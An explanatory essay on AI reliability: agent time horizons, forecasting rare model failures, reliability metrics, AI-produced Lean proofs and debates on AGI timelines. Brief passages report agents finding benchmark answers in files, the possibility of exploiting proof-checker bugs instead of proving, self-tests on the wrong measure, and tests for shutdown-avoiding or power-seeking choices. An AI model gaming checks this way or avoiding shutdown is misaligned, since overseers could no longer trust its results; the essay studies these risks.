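| Share of mistakes repaired | Unrepaired mistakes | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 steps | 0.004% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 steps | 37% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 steps | 90% |
| 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 steps | 99% |

The agent makes the same number of mistakes in every row, but better repair raises its success rate from near zero to 99%. Progress on long tasks therefore doesn't require nearly perfect steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks (2025)*, an earlier version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes.

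A checker, a procedure that reliably distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, makes repair easier still. In Ord's model, an agent with a 12-hour half-life completes a 12-hour task half the time. If the task is divided into 12 one-hour parts, the agent has a 5.6% chance of failing each one. If each part is tested and the agent can retry a failed part once, its success rate on the whole task rises to 96%, and with two retries to 99.8%. Zhao saw a similar benefit in the arithmetic problem. When Qwen3-8B received the correct value after step 24 and did the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about that of a short task.

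These figures assume that each retry has an independent chance of success. More attempts of the same kind would probably have helped little on the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time. If 3% of one-hour parts contain something the agent can't handle however often it tries, it will fail at least 31% of 12-hour tasks, even with a perfect checker. Rare cases therefore matter more on longer tasks, because an agent is much more likely to meet one in a week of work than in an hour.

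Large, well-specified projects suit agents because tests expose many of their mistakes. Cotra cites agents that wrote a browser or a C compiler, or ported a large game, projects that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured time horizons suggested.

Other mistakes produce no error message. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and found that they were too easy to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. But the model still sometimes misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. An agent that optimises the wrong measure can still pass every test it writes for itself. Faisal reports that METR's November update found a similar divide, with models still behind people on work that requires judgement.

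### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

A 50% chance of success is far too low for many uses, and readers have asked METR for a time horizon at 99% reliability. METR replies that this would require many more tasks, and that they would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take on them. The result would also depend heavily on the choice of fitted curve and on any broken tasks. If one task in 100 has a faulty scorer, a perfect agent would appear to be only 99% reliable.

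By the 3/n rule, an agent would have to complete about 300 independent tasks of one length without a failure for METR to be confident that it succeeds on more than 99% of tasks of that length. METR had 228 tasks of all lengths in January. Repeating each task more often wouldn't make up for the shortage, because an agent tends to get the same result on the same task. Researchers at Princeton have proposed measuring reliability separately from average success, partly by checking how consistent an agent is across runs.

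METR nevertheless expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at very similar rates. This holds in Ord's model, where a lower hazard rate lengthens every horizon by the same factor. Forecasters who use time horizons to predict when AGI will arrive need some such assumption if the work they have in mind requires high reliability.

Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Opus 4.6 gives some reason for doubt. In a year, the 50% horizon grew about twelvefold, from 59 minutes to 12 hours, while the 80% horizon grew only slightly more than fourfold, from 15 minutes to just over an hour. Using Barry's figures with Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks removed, the 50% horizon grew about ninefold and the 80% horizon about eightfold, although removing the older model's failures on easy tasks would probably have raised its 80% horizon as well. How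 soon agents reach 99% may therefore depend more on whether they stop failing occasional easy tasks than on how quickly they master longer ones.

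## Measuring rare failures of language models before deployment

METR would need about 300 runs without a failure to confirm 99% reliability, and the developer of a widely used chatbot may want far more than 99%. If the chatbot handles a billion requests a day and fails badly on one in a million, it will fail badly about 1,000 times a day. Yet a developer who tries 3,000 typical requests before release has only a 0.3% chance of seeing such a failure.

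| Failure rate | Chance that a test of 3,000 requests shows at least one failure | Failures a day in a billion requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0003% | 1 |

Confirming with 95% confidence that a model fails on fewer than one in a million requests takes about 3 million test requests without a failure, according to the 3/n rule, and a person or an automated grader has to judge every answer.

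### Forecasting from small probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) shows how to learn more from a small test by estimating the probability that each query produces a bad answer. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may answer the same query safely 99 times and badly once. A test that collects one answer per query will probably miss the bad one. To estimate the probability, researchers can sample many answers and count the bad ones, or calculate the probability that the model gives to one specific bad answer, which takes much less computing power.

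They then track how the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. Let p(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

−ln p(n) = C/n^c

where the constants C and c come from the ten riskiest queries in the test. This formula relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three types of curve. The researchers assume one of these, the Gumbel type, after converting each probability p to a score of −ln(−ln p). On that scale the forecast is a straight line, which they extend to larger numbers of queries.

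Suppose one query in 100 fails at least 0.01% of the time, and one in 1,000 fails at least 1% of the time. With a tenfold increase in the number of queries, the failure probability has risen to its square root, from 0.0001 to 0.01. If this pattern continues, one query in 10,000 will fail at least 10% of the time, one in 100,000 at least 32%, and one in a million at least 56%. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no failures.

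A developer can use the curve to forecast the highest failure probability of any query, the share of queries whose failure probability exceeds some threshold, or the chance of at least one failure overall. That chance can be high even if each query is very unlikely to fail. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They also gave a Claude model various job descriptions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They fitted the curve to between 100 and 1,000 queries and usually checked its forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The table gives the average factor by which the forecasts were off, both for this method and for a simpler one that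 fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ones.

| What they forecast | Extreme-value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous information: highest failure probability | 50 | 250 |
| Dangerous information: share of queries above a threshold (from 1,000 queries) | 6 | 11,000 |
| Dangerous information: chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 queries) | 20 | 320 |
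| Misaligned choices: highest failure probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of job descriptions above 50% | 11 | 13,000 |

The probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points despite the factor of 50. The researchers also report that 72% of these forecasts came within a factor of ten. If the factor of 50 covers the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

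### When the forecasts break down

The forecasts apply only if future queries resemble those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the future queries from the same source, so they did not test whether the forecasts hold when attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it. A developer also has to know which failure to look for and have a way to recognise it.

Relying on ten queries makes the fit sensitive to chance. In the example above, the curve predicts that about one query in 540,000 will fail more than half the time. If one query in 100 had failed at least once in 1,000 tries, instead of once in 10,000, the prediction would be one in 47 million.

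The researchers extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extrapolating by a factor of a million, and a small test may not reach the part of the tail where the straight line applies. The researchers think larger extrapolations could work, and suggest updating the forecast with data from live use.

A developer could instead search for queries that cause failures, much as researchers trained opponents to beat KataGo. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to occur in normal use, and can also miss failures that will occur.

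### Twelve measures of reliability

A user who gives an agent ordinary work also wants to know whether it will fail the same task again and whether it can tell that it has failed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examined these questions by testing 15 models on two benchmarks. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer requests for an airline. The paper used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier study found errors in the other 24.

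The agents attempted each task five times under the same conditions. They were also tested with reworded instructions, faulty tools and changed data formats. After each task, the agent was asked how confident it was, and a language model judged whether it had broken any rules.

| Dimension | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same |
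| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool faults, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate (calibration), whether it is higher on successes than on failures (discrimination), and a score that combines both |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An agent that solves the same 60% of tasks in every run scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of success on every run of every task scores about 0.23.

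Prompt robustness is accuracy with reworded instructions divided by accuracy with the original ones, capped at 1. If rewording lowers accuracy from 80% to 68%, the score is 0.85.

The combined predictability score, based on the Brier score from statistics, is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's confidence between 0 and 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If an agent is 90% confident, its squared error is 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

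Overall reliability is the average of the scores for consistency, predictability and robustness, with the combined score used as the predictability score. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but disastrous action.

In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranged from 17% to 80% across τ-bench and GAIA, while reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Princeton's *Benchmark* pages list two agents with the same reliability on GAIA, 0.82, although one answered 26% of questions correctly and the other 76%. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

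Most models handled faulty tools well, but some did much worse after a simple rewording. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying wrong answers. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The newest models broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

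### Whether reliability really lagged behind accuracy

Reliability scores started high, so they had less room to rise than accuracy did. A fairer comparison is between the percentage reduction in failures and the percentage reduction in reliability's gap from a perfect score of 1. The next table makes this comparison using scores from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, its *Agent* page on GPT-5.5 and its *Provider* page on Google.

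| Older and newer model | Benchmark | Failure rate | Reduction in failures | Reliability | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 | τ-bench | 39.7% to 20.5% | 48% | 0.81 to 0.89 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | τ-bench | 41.0% to 19.2% | 53% | 0.72 to 0.86 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | τ-bench | 28.2% to 17.9% | 37% | 0.81 to 0.86 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash | GAIA | 53.3% to 20.8% | 61% | 0.74 to 0.84 | 38% |
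| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | GAIA | 47.5% to 23.8% | 50% | 0.78 to 0.82 | 18% |

Reliability lagged in every pair, but only slightly in two of the three τ-bench comparisons. The lag was much clearer on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

How an index weights consistency and predictability makes a large difference. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate model, and GPT-5.5 both score 0.72 on consistency, but they score 0.43 and 0.82 on predictability. An index based only on consistency would show no progress from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while one based only on predictability would nearly double.

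Predictability also partly measures accuracy. An agent that always claims to be 100% confident gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Across the 15 agents, the correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. Without predictability, average reliability would be 0.82 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.84 for GPT-5.5, so separating reliability from accuracy more strictly would make the lag look larger.

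A high reliability score can also mean that an agent fails consistently. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives the model a reliability of 0.70, although it solved only 20.5% of the tasks. Rewording the instructions did not lower its accuracy, but its accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall.

Results from newer models weaken one part of the finding. The four most accurate models have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, while ten of the other eleven score between 0.55 and 0.73. The exception, Claude 3 Haiku, usually fails. An agent would score about 0.85 if its five runs all agreed on 77% of tasks and one run differed on the rest.

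The researchers also had to correct this metric because an earlier version gave a score of zero to every task without five identical outcomes, which made agents look less consistent than they were. They also stopped agents from finding GAIA's answers in a file and on websites. The general trend remained after both changes. But the study doesn't include GPT-6 Astra, and its tests are too small to measure reliability levels such as 99.9%. An agent that solved all 26 τ-bench tasks could still have a failure rate of about 11%.

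In *New Paper*, a post about the earlier version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that if reliability kept rising at the same rate, agents would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. They also accept that reliability might not matter separately if accuracy became high enough. At 99% accuracy, for example, outcome consistency can't be below 0.96. They think agents would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy for unsupervised, high-stakes work, and they doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach it.

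The share of failures that comes from inconsistency depends on the tasks. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports a test of 18 models on routine business tasks. Toloka sells AI evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. GPT-5.5 came first, solving 52% of tasks on all five runs. The most generous scoring raised this only to about 60%, so most of its failures were on tasks it could not do, rather than tasks it did inconsistently.

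### Whether failures repeat within a bounded job

If an agent keeps failing in the same ways, a developer can list those failures and fix them. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Architecture of Errors* that this works within a bounded job, such as reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction. The inputs, users, sources and standards stay fixed, so the same few kinds of failure recur and a finite list of fixes can cover most of them. In an unbounded domain, new kinds can keep appearing, so no finite list can cover them all. Failures can still be rare when there are many possible kinds, as with the faults in Wentworth's imaginary car.

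The case that model failures fall into a limited number of types draws on about 60 published results. ErrorAtlas sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and most failures fall into the largest few. In a study of 14 models on a programming test, two types of error accounted for 86% of failures.

A single fix cannot always remove a whole category of error. One of the two programming errors was AssertionError, which in such a test generally means that the program ran but gave a wrong answer, and many different misunderstandings can lead to that. Arbuzov and colleagues recognise that published categories are only a rough guide to the underlying kinds of failure, but they also point out that one fix can cover several categories. For instance, letting a model run Python code can prevent mistakes in arithmetic, counting and dates.

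If there are N kinds of failure, fixing the m most common ones removes an estimated ln m / ln N of all failures. With 17 kinds, five fixes remove 57% of failures and ten remove 81%. But even if every fix works perfectly, adding one nine of reliability (a tenfold cut in failures) takes 13 fixes, and adding two nines (a hundredfold cut) takes all 17.

The argument also depends on how quickly new kinds turn up. The researchers assume that the number found grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed, until the list is complete. They estimate that finding five more kinds takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many.

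Logarithmic growth in the number of known kinds of failure is an empirical assumption, and a power law of frequencies would lead to faster growth. In the worked model with a = 1, the number of kinds found grows with the square root of the number of observations. Suppose a company has found 17 kinds and then observes 100 times as many failures. It would know of about 26 kinds under the logarithmic assumption and 170 under the square-root rule.

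Arbuzov and colleagues say that nobody has yet counted the distinct kinds of failure in larger and larger samples of failures from one fixed job, a test that would decide between these patterns. A company could run this test on its own records and also apply the Good-Turing estimate to them.

A new model can fail in different ways from its predecessor, even on the same job. Toloka's *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that GPT-5.6 did worse than its predecessor on repeated business workflows, while all eleven other upgrades Toloka tested within model families brought improvements. Toloka could not rule out an unannounced change in how the provider ran the models. In about two-thirds of the cases that got worse, the agent wrote a wrong value or took an unnecessary action, such as opening a duplicate ticket. Because most of the failures were of these two kinds, they may be easy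 to fix, but a company that had fixed only its old model's failures could have missed them.

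## Mathematical proofs: where occasional success is enough

In mathematics, a success rate of about 6% has produced some of the most important results in decades, whereas an agent that handled only 6% of airline customers' requests correctly would be useless. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and, in October 2026, released papers on 372 of them. It reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

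### The results of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, wrote in December that AI systems, and people with heavy AI assistance, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. djbinder considers this unprecedented in the history of science.

In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The company released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) in August. According to Scientific American, its model proved in September that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, sometimes predict an infinite speed.

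The October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Many optimisation problems take too long to solve exactly, so programmers settle for approximate answers. The conjecture implies that for many of these problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard, which means a fast method probably doesn't exist. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, calling the model's central construction "some alien craziness". OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs.

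On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis says that all the "nontrivial" zeros of the Riemann zeta function have a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. OpenAI's October papers had already shown that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

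Most of OpenAI's 372 results were general proofs, according to Leech and colleagues. Only 21% were counterexamples, even though a counterexample is often easier to check than a general proof.

### Why one success is enough

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and a checker rejects every wrong proof. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or 0.7%, so the chance of at least one proof is 99.3%. An agent that must get 500 steps right in a row, with a 99% chance on each, has the same 0.7% chance of succeeding. To finish 99.3% of such tasks, it would have to make no more than about one error in 76,000 steps.

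A proof is also a long series of steps, and a mistake in any of them can ruin it. Alpöge's proof has 17 million lines of Lean code. If one line in a million contained an uncorrected error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about one in 24 million. The checker removes this difficulty by testing small parts separately. Suppose a proof needs 20 intermediate results, and the model has a 10% chance of proving each one per attempt. Its chance of getting all 20 right in a single attempt is 1 in 10^20. If it can check each result and keep the correct ones, it needs 200 attempts on average.

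Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the model has some chance of solving every problem. The table shows what happens if it has no chance of solving some of them. In every column, the average success rate on a first attempt is 1%.

| Attempts per problem | Every problem has a 1% chance per attempt | Half have a 2% chance, the rest none | A tenth have a 10% chance, the rest none |
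|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 50% | 10% |

A developer who tries each problem once can't tell these cases apart. More attempts will distinguish them but can't overcome the limit in the last two columns. Overcoming it takes a better model, a new idea from a person, or a different approach.

The two most famous results of the autumn came about differently. OpenAI said that most of its results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). It therefore gained mainly from trying many problems, and its 6% success rate doesn't show how many of the others it would solve with more attempts. Alpöge used his expertise to guide Claude through months of repeated work on his proof, according to coverage summarised in *A claimed proof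 of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

Failed attempts cost money but do little other harm. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing cost of a result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, each full solution cost between about $1,700 and $17,000, including all the problems that the model didn't solve. (The result on the zeros of the Riemann function probably took far more.)

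### Software with a checker

Software developers can use the same method when they already have a working program to copy. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. One engineer supervising Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days. That is far more than one person could read carefully in that time, so the project depended on automatic tests. Bun's tests are mostly JavaScript and TypeScript programs, so they can run on both the old version and the new one.

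Hobbyists have used AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that this suits AI agents because they can automatically check the result against the original. In the strictest version, the hobbyist compiles a reconstructed function and compares the output with the original machine code, byte by byte. If they differ, the agent tries again.

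An exact match is a stronger check than a test suite because it shows that the function will do what the original does in every situation, including ones no player has ever reached. A test suite covers only the situations someone thought to test, so a converted program can pass every test and still behave differently elsewhere. Developers are most likely to have left out rare situations, which makes passing the tests weak evidence about the long tail. However, an exact match reproduces the original's bugs and doesn't show whether the new code is easy to understand.

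### How reliable the checker has to be

When a model can try repeatedly, it can be much less reliable on each attempt, but the checker must be more reliable. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and one in 1,000 wrong answers.

| Share of attempts that are right | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

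On harder problems, the checker receives more wrong answers for each right one. A checker that is good enough for routine work may therefore be nearly useless on a problem the model almost never solves. Making more attempts doesn't help, because it increases the number of right and wrong answers the checker accepts in the same proportion.

Lean's core is a small program called the kernel, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), people found very few serious bugs of this kind for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. A short spike of discoveries followed, in Lean and other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, though Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone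 asked it to.

Lean's developers encourage people to run a proof through several checkers, because separately written programs are less likely to share a bug. By December there were 36 checkers. Breitner built one called con-leche and verified it with a formal proof.

These precautions helped the Lean community settle the Riemann hypothesis in a day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

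- Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Lean's kernel and several other checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof.

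Written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge did not publish it as an ordinary paper. Without a mechanical checker, mathematicians might have needed years to decide whether to believe it.

### Proving the right statement

The first and third of those checks were necessary because a valid proof can prove the wrong thing. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that someone has to read the formal statement and judge whether it matches the conjecture. A mistake here produces "a theorem that is true and off target" without causing an error message.

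Checking that the formal statement matches the original problem was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because the formal statement is short and already existed. The statement of OpenAI's result on the zeros of the zeta function is also only nine lines long. But OpenAI's October release covered hundreds of problems. Four days later, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones.

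The gap between what a proof verifies and what people want is wider outside mathematics. A reader commenting on *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) argues that formal verification can show that a program follows its specification, but not that the specification is what its owner wanted. The commenter expects the expensive human work to shift to writing specifications for uses such as security policies and financial contracts. Making proofs easier to produce would still help, since people could revise a specification and recheck the program against it more often.

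A specification can also leave out something people value. When OpenAI released its papers, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed an AI model's help to read it. Lean can establish that a theorem is true, but mathematicians also want to know why it is true and where else the ideas might work.

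### When there is no formal checker

Some open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* need only a small, purpose-built program to check any proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. A computer can quickly compare all 222,778 pairs of rows, so nobody needs to know how a model found the grid.

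Most proofs in ordinary prose are harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on all ten problems of First Proof, a set of research-level questions in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that such answers are hard to verify without expert review.

Only 42% of the problems in the October release came with a complete Lean proof, which left about 216 without one. OpenAI warned in its notes that some of these results "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). By 10 October, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. If all 17 were among the 216, people had found problems in about 8% of them within four days. Leech and colleagues point out that repairs are normal in research mathematics, and a flawed proof can often be mended. Still, the model had not caught these mistakes before release.

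AI models can be useful critics. On the day Alpöge released his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo attempting to prove the same hypothesis. Torres reports that readers using AI models identified problems in it within hours, while human experts would have needed much longer to read the whole draft. But confirming a reported mistake is easier than confirming that there are none, since an expert can go straight to the page in question. To rely on a model's approval, people need to know how often it accepts a wrong proof, which can't be measured from a single success at finding errors.

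In the Princeton study of reliability, newer models were no better than older ones at identifying their own wrong answers on GAIA, a benchmark for agents. A model reviewing its answer may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Asking a different model could help, but two models trained on similar data may share the same gap, just as cars running the same software can misread the same row of cones.

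### Actions that allow only one attempt

Even a perfect checker helps little if it can evaluate an action only after the harm is done. A self-driving car can't approach the same closed lane 500 times and keep the best result. An agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong person may detect the mistake immediately and still be unable to undo it.

Developers can sometimes run the attempts where failure is harmless. An agent can edit a copy of a database before changing the real one, and a car's software can compare several possible paths before the car moves. This works only as far as the copy or the prediction matches reality. Generating more paths won't expose a danger that the simulator leaves out, such as Koopman's cable leash.

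## Do rare failures put AGI far off? The arguments on each side

Many jobs include actions that allow only one attempt, and much of their work has no reliable checker. People who expect AGI to take a long time think rare failures in such work will be as stubborn as they have been on the road. Their argument has four premises, though they often leave the last one unstated:

1. AGI has to work in open-ended situations, which nobody can list in advance.
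2. Rare cases are more varied there than in driving.
3. Each further nine of reliability costs about as much work as the last.
4. Current AI is still several nines short.

If all four are true and the pace of work stays about the same, AGI is many years away.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy made this argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Carnegie Mellon University had demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy took a Waymo ride around Palo Alto that went perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He now calls the years since a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, he said, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines during his five years there.

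Karpathy applied the argument only where mistakes have serious consequences. He included professional software, where one error can expose millions of people's personal data, and thought software in general had more "surface area" than driving. Fortune (2025) reported his conclusion that AGI was at least a decade away.

Two or three nines in five years is one nine every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, an AI system that needed four more nines would take 7 to 10 years to reach them. Karpathy didn't derive his forecast this way, and his count of nines was a rough recollection.

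"The same amount of work" could also mean equal effort or equal time for each nine. If it means equal effort, more effort per year brings each nine sooner. Four nines that would take eight years at a steady pace would take 2.7 years if the effort doubled every year. But if he meant equal time in an industry whose resources already grow exponentially, as in the lookup-table model, those resources would have to grow even faster to shorten the wait. His experience at Tesla doesn't show which reading is right.

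### What changed his view of agents

In the same interview, Karpathy said of AI agents that "they just don't work". He soon changed his mind. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026), he went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving about 80% to agents in December. He thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

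Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, found no progress on the obstacles people had blamed, such as models' inability to keep learning after training. He argued that more data and computing power had made mistakes on each step rare enough that delegating work to models saved time. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reported that Karpathy joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research.

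Karpathy revised his opinion of how useful agents are to a programmer who supervises them, but he still advised people to watch agents "like a hawk" when the code matters. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-written account of a talk, which he published himself, describes an agent that matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address. A customer who paid with one address and logged in with another might never receive the credits. A test customer with a single address would not have revealed the fault. Someone can believe in the march of nines and still find such an agent valuable after one or two nines of reliability.

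### Why Marcus, Brooks and others expect delay

Gary Marcus argues in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* that unusual circumstances often confound machine learning, and that more complicated fields have more of them. He expects the troubles of driverless cars to recur in automated doctors, virtual assistants and home robots unless researchers develop new methods. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025), he says that scaling alone has failed to produce AGI.

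Marcus, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, argues more generally that generative AI fails on cases far enough from its training examples. This claim is hard to test unless someone measures how far a case is from those examples before finding out whether the model fails on it. Novelty alone doesn't make these systems fail, since KataGo plays superbly in positions that weren't in its training and AI models have proved previously unproved theorems. Marcus also predicted that the industry would collapse as people recognised the problem. But by July 2026 it was earning more than $50 billion a year, according to Wiblin, so customers have found plenty of uses for systems that still fail on outliers.

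The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more concerned with how slowly technology spreads. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of large-scale deployment. He expects developers to surround language models with mechanisms that keep them "boxed in", and thinks most of these don't exist yet.

Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, adds that outside events usually delay new technology. He also reports that nobody has demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter. One of his companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he knows the problem well. However, most of his forecasts give the earliest year something could happen. They are correct no matter how late it happens, so a good record doesn't show that he can predict when a technology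 will succeed.

On LessWrong, Vance pointed to benchmarks that measure average performance, while Wentworth pointed to the huge number of unrelated faults that each need their own fix.

These explanations lead to different expectations about AGI. Karpathy thinks enough work should solve the remaining problems, while Marcus thinks more of the same work won't be enough. If Brooks is right, a laboratory could build AGI years before most employers use it. Wentworth's argument is weaker if training on one rare case helps with others.

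### Human error as the standard

People fail on rare cases too, so an AI system could reach human level without being close to perfect. How much this lowers the reliability required depends on the job.

Human reliability is still high in driving. Patel put the human rate at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. Those two figures don't match for a typical driver, who at 12,000 miles a year would take 33 years to cover 400,000 miles, but either one implies thousands of hours of driving between mistakes.

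The standard seems lower in software work. The professionals in METR's data failed about half of the 90-minute tasks, so an agent could match them with far less reliability than driving requires.

Agents that fail at the same rate as people can still cause more failures in total, because they can do much more work. Suppose a coding agent working at human speed breaks an important system once in every seven years of continuous work. A company that ran 100 of them continuously would have such a failure about every 26 days. Copies of one model also tend to repeat the same mistake. These are good reasons to supervise agents, but they don't show that a single agent is less capable than a person.

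### Cheap mistakes and expensive ones

Errors that would be unacceptable in driving are acceptable in much office work. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which agents completed METR's tasks for about 3% of what people would cost. The savings leave a lot of money to cover mistakes.

Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it and $3 when an agent does it, and the person never fails. The agent is cheaper as long as its failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure is below $97. If a failure costs $1,000, the agent can fail almost 10% of the time. If it costs $1 million, the agent can fail only about once in 10,000 tasks. Each tenfold increase in the cost of a mistake therefore calls for one more nine. (Real people do fail, so only the agent's additional failures count against it.)

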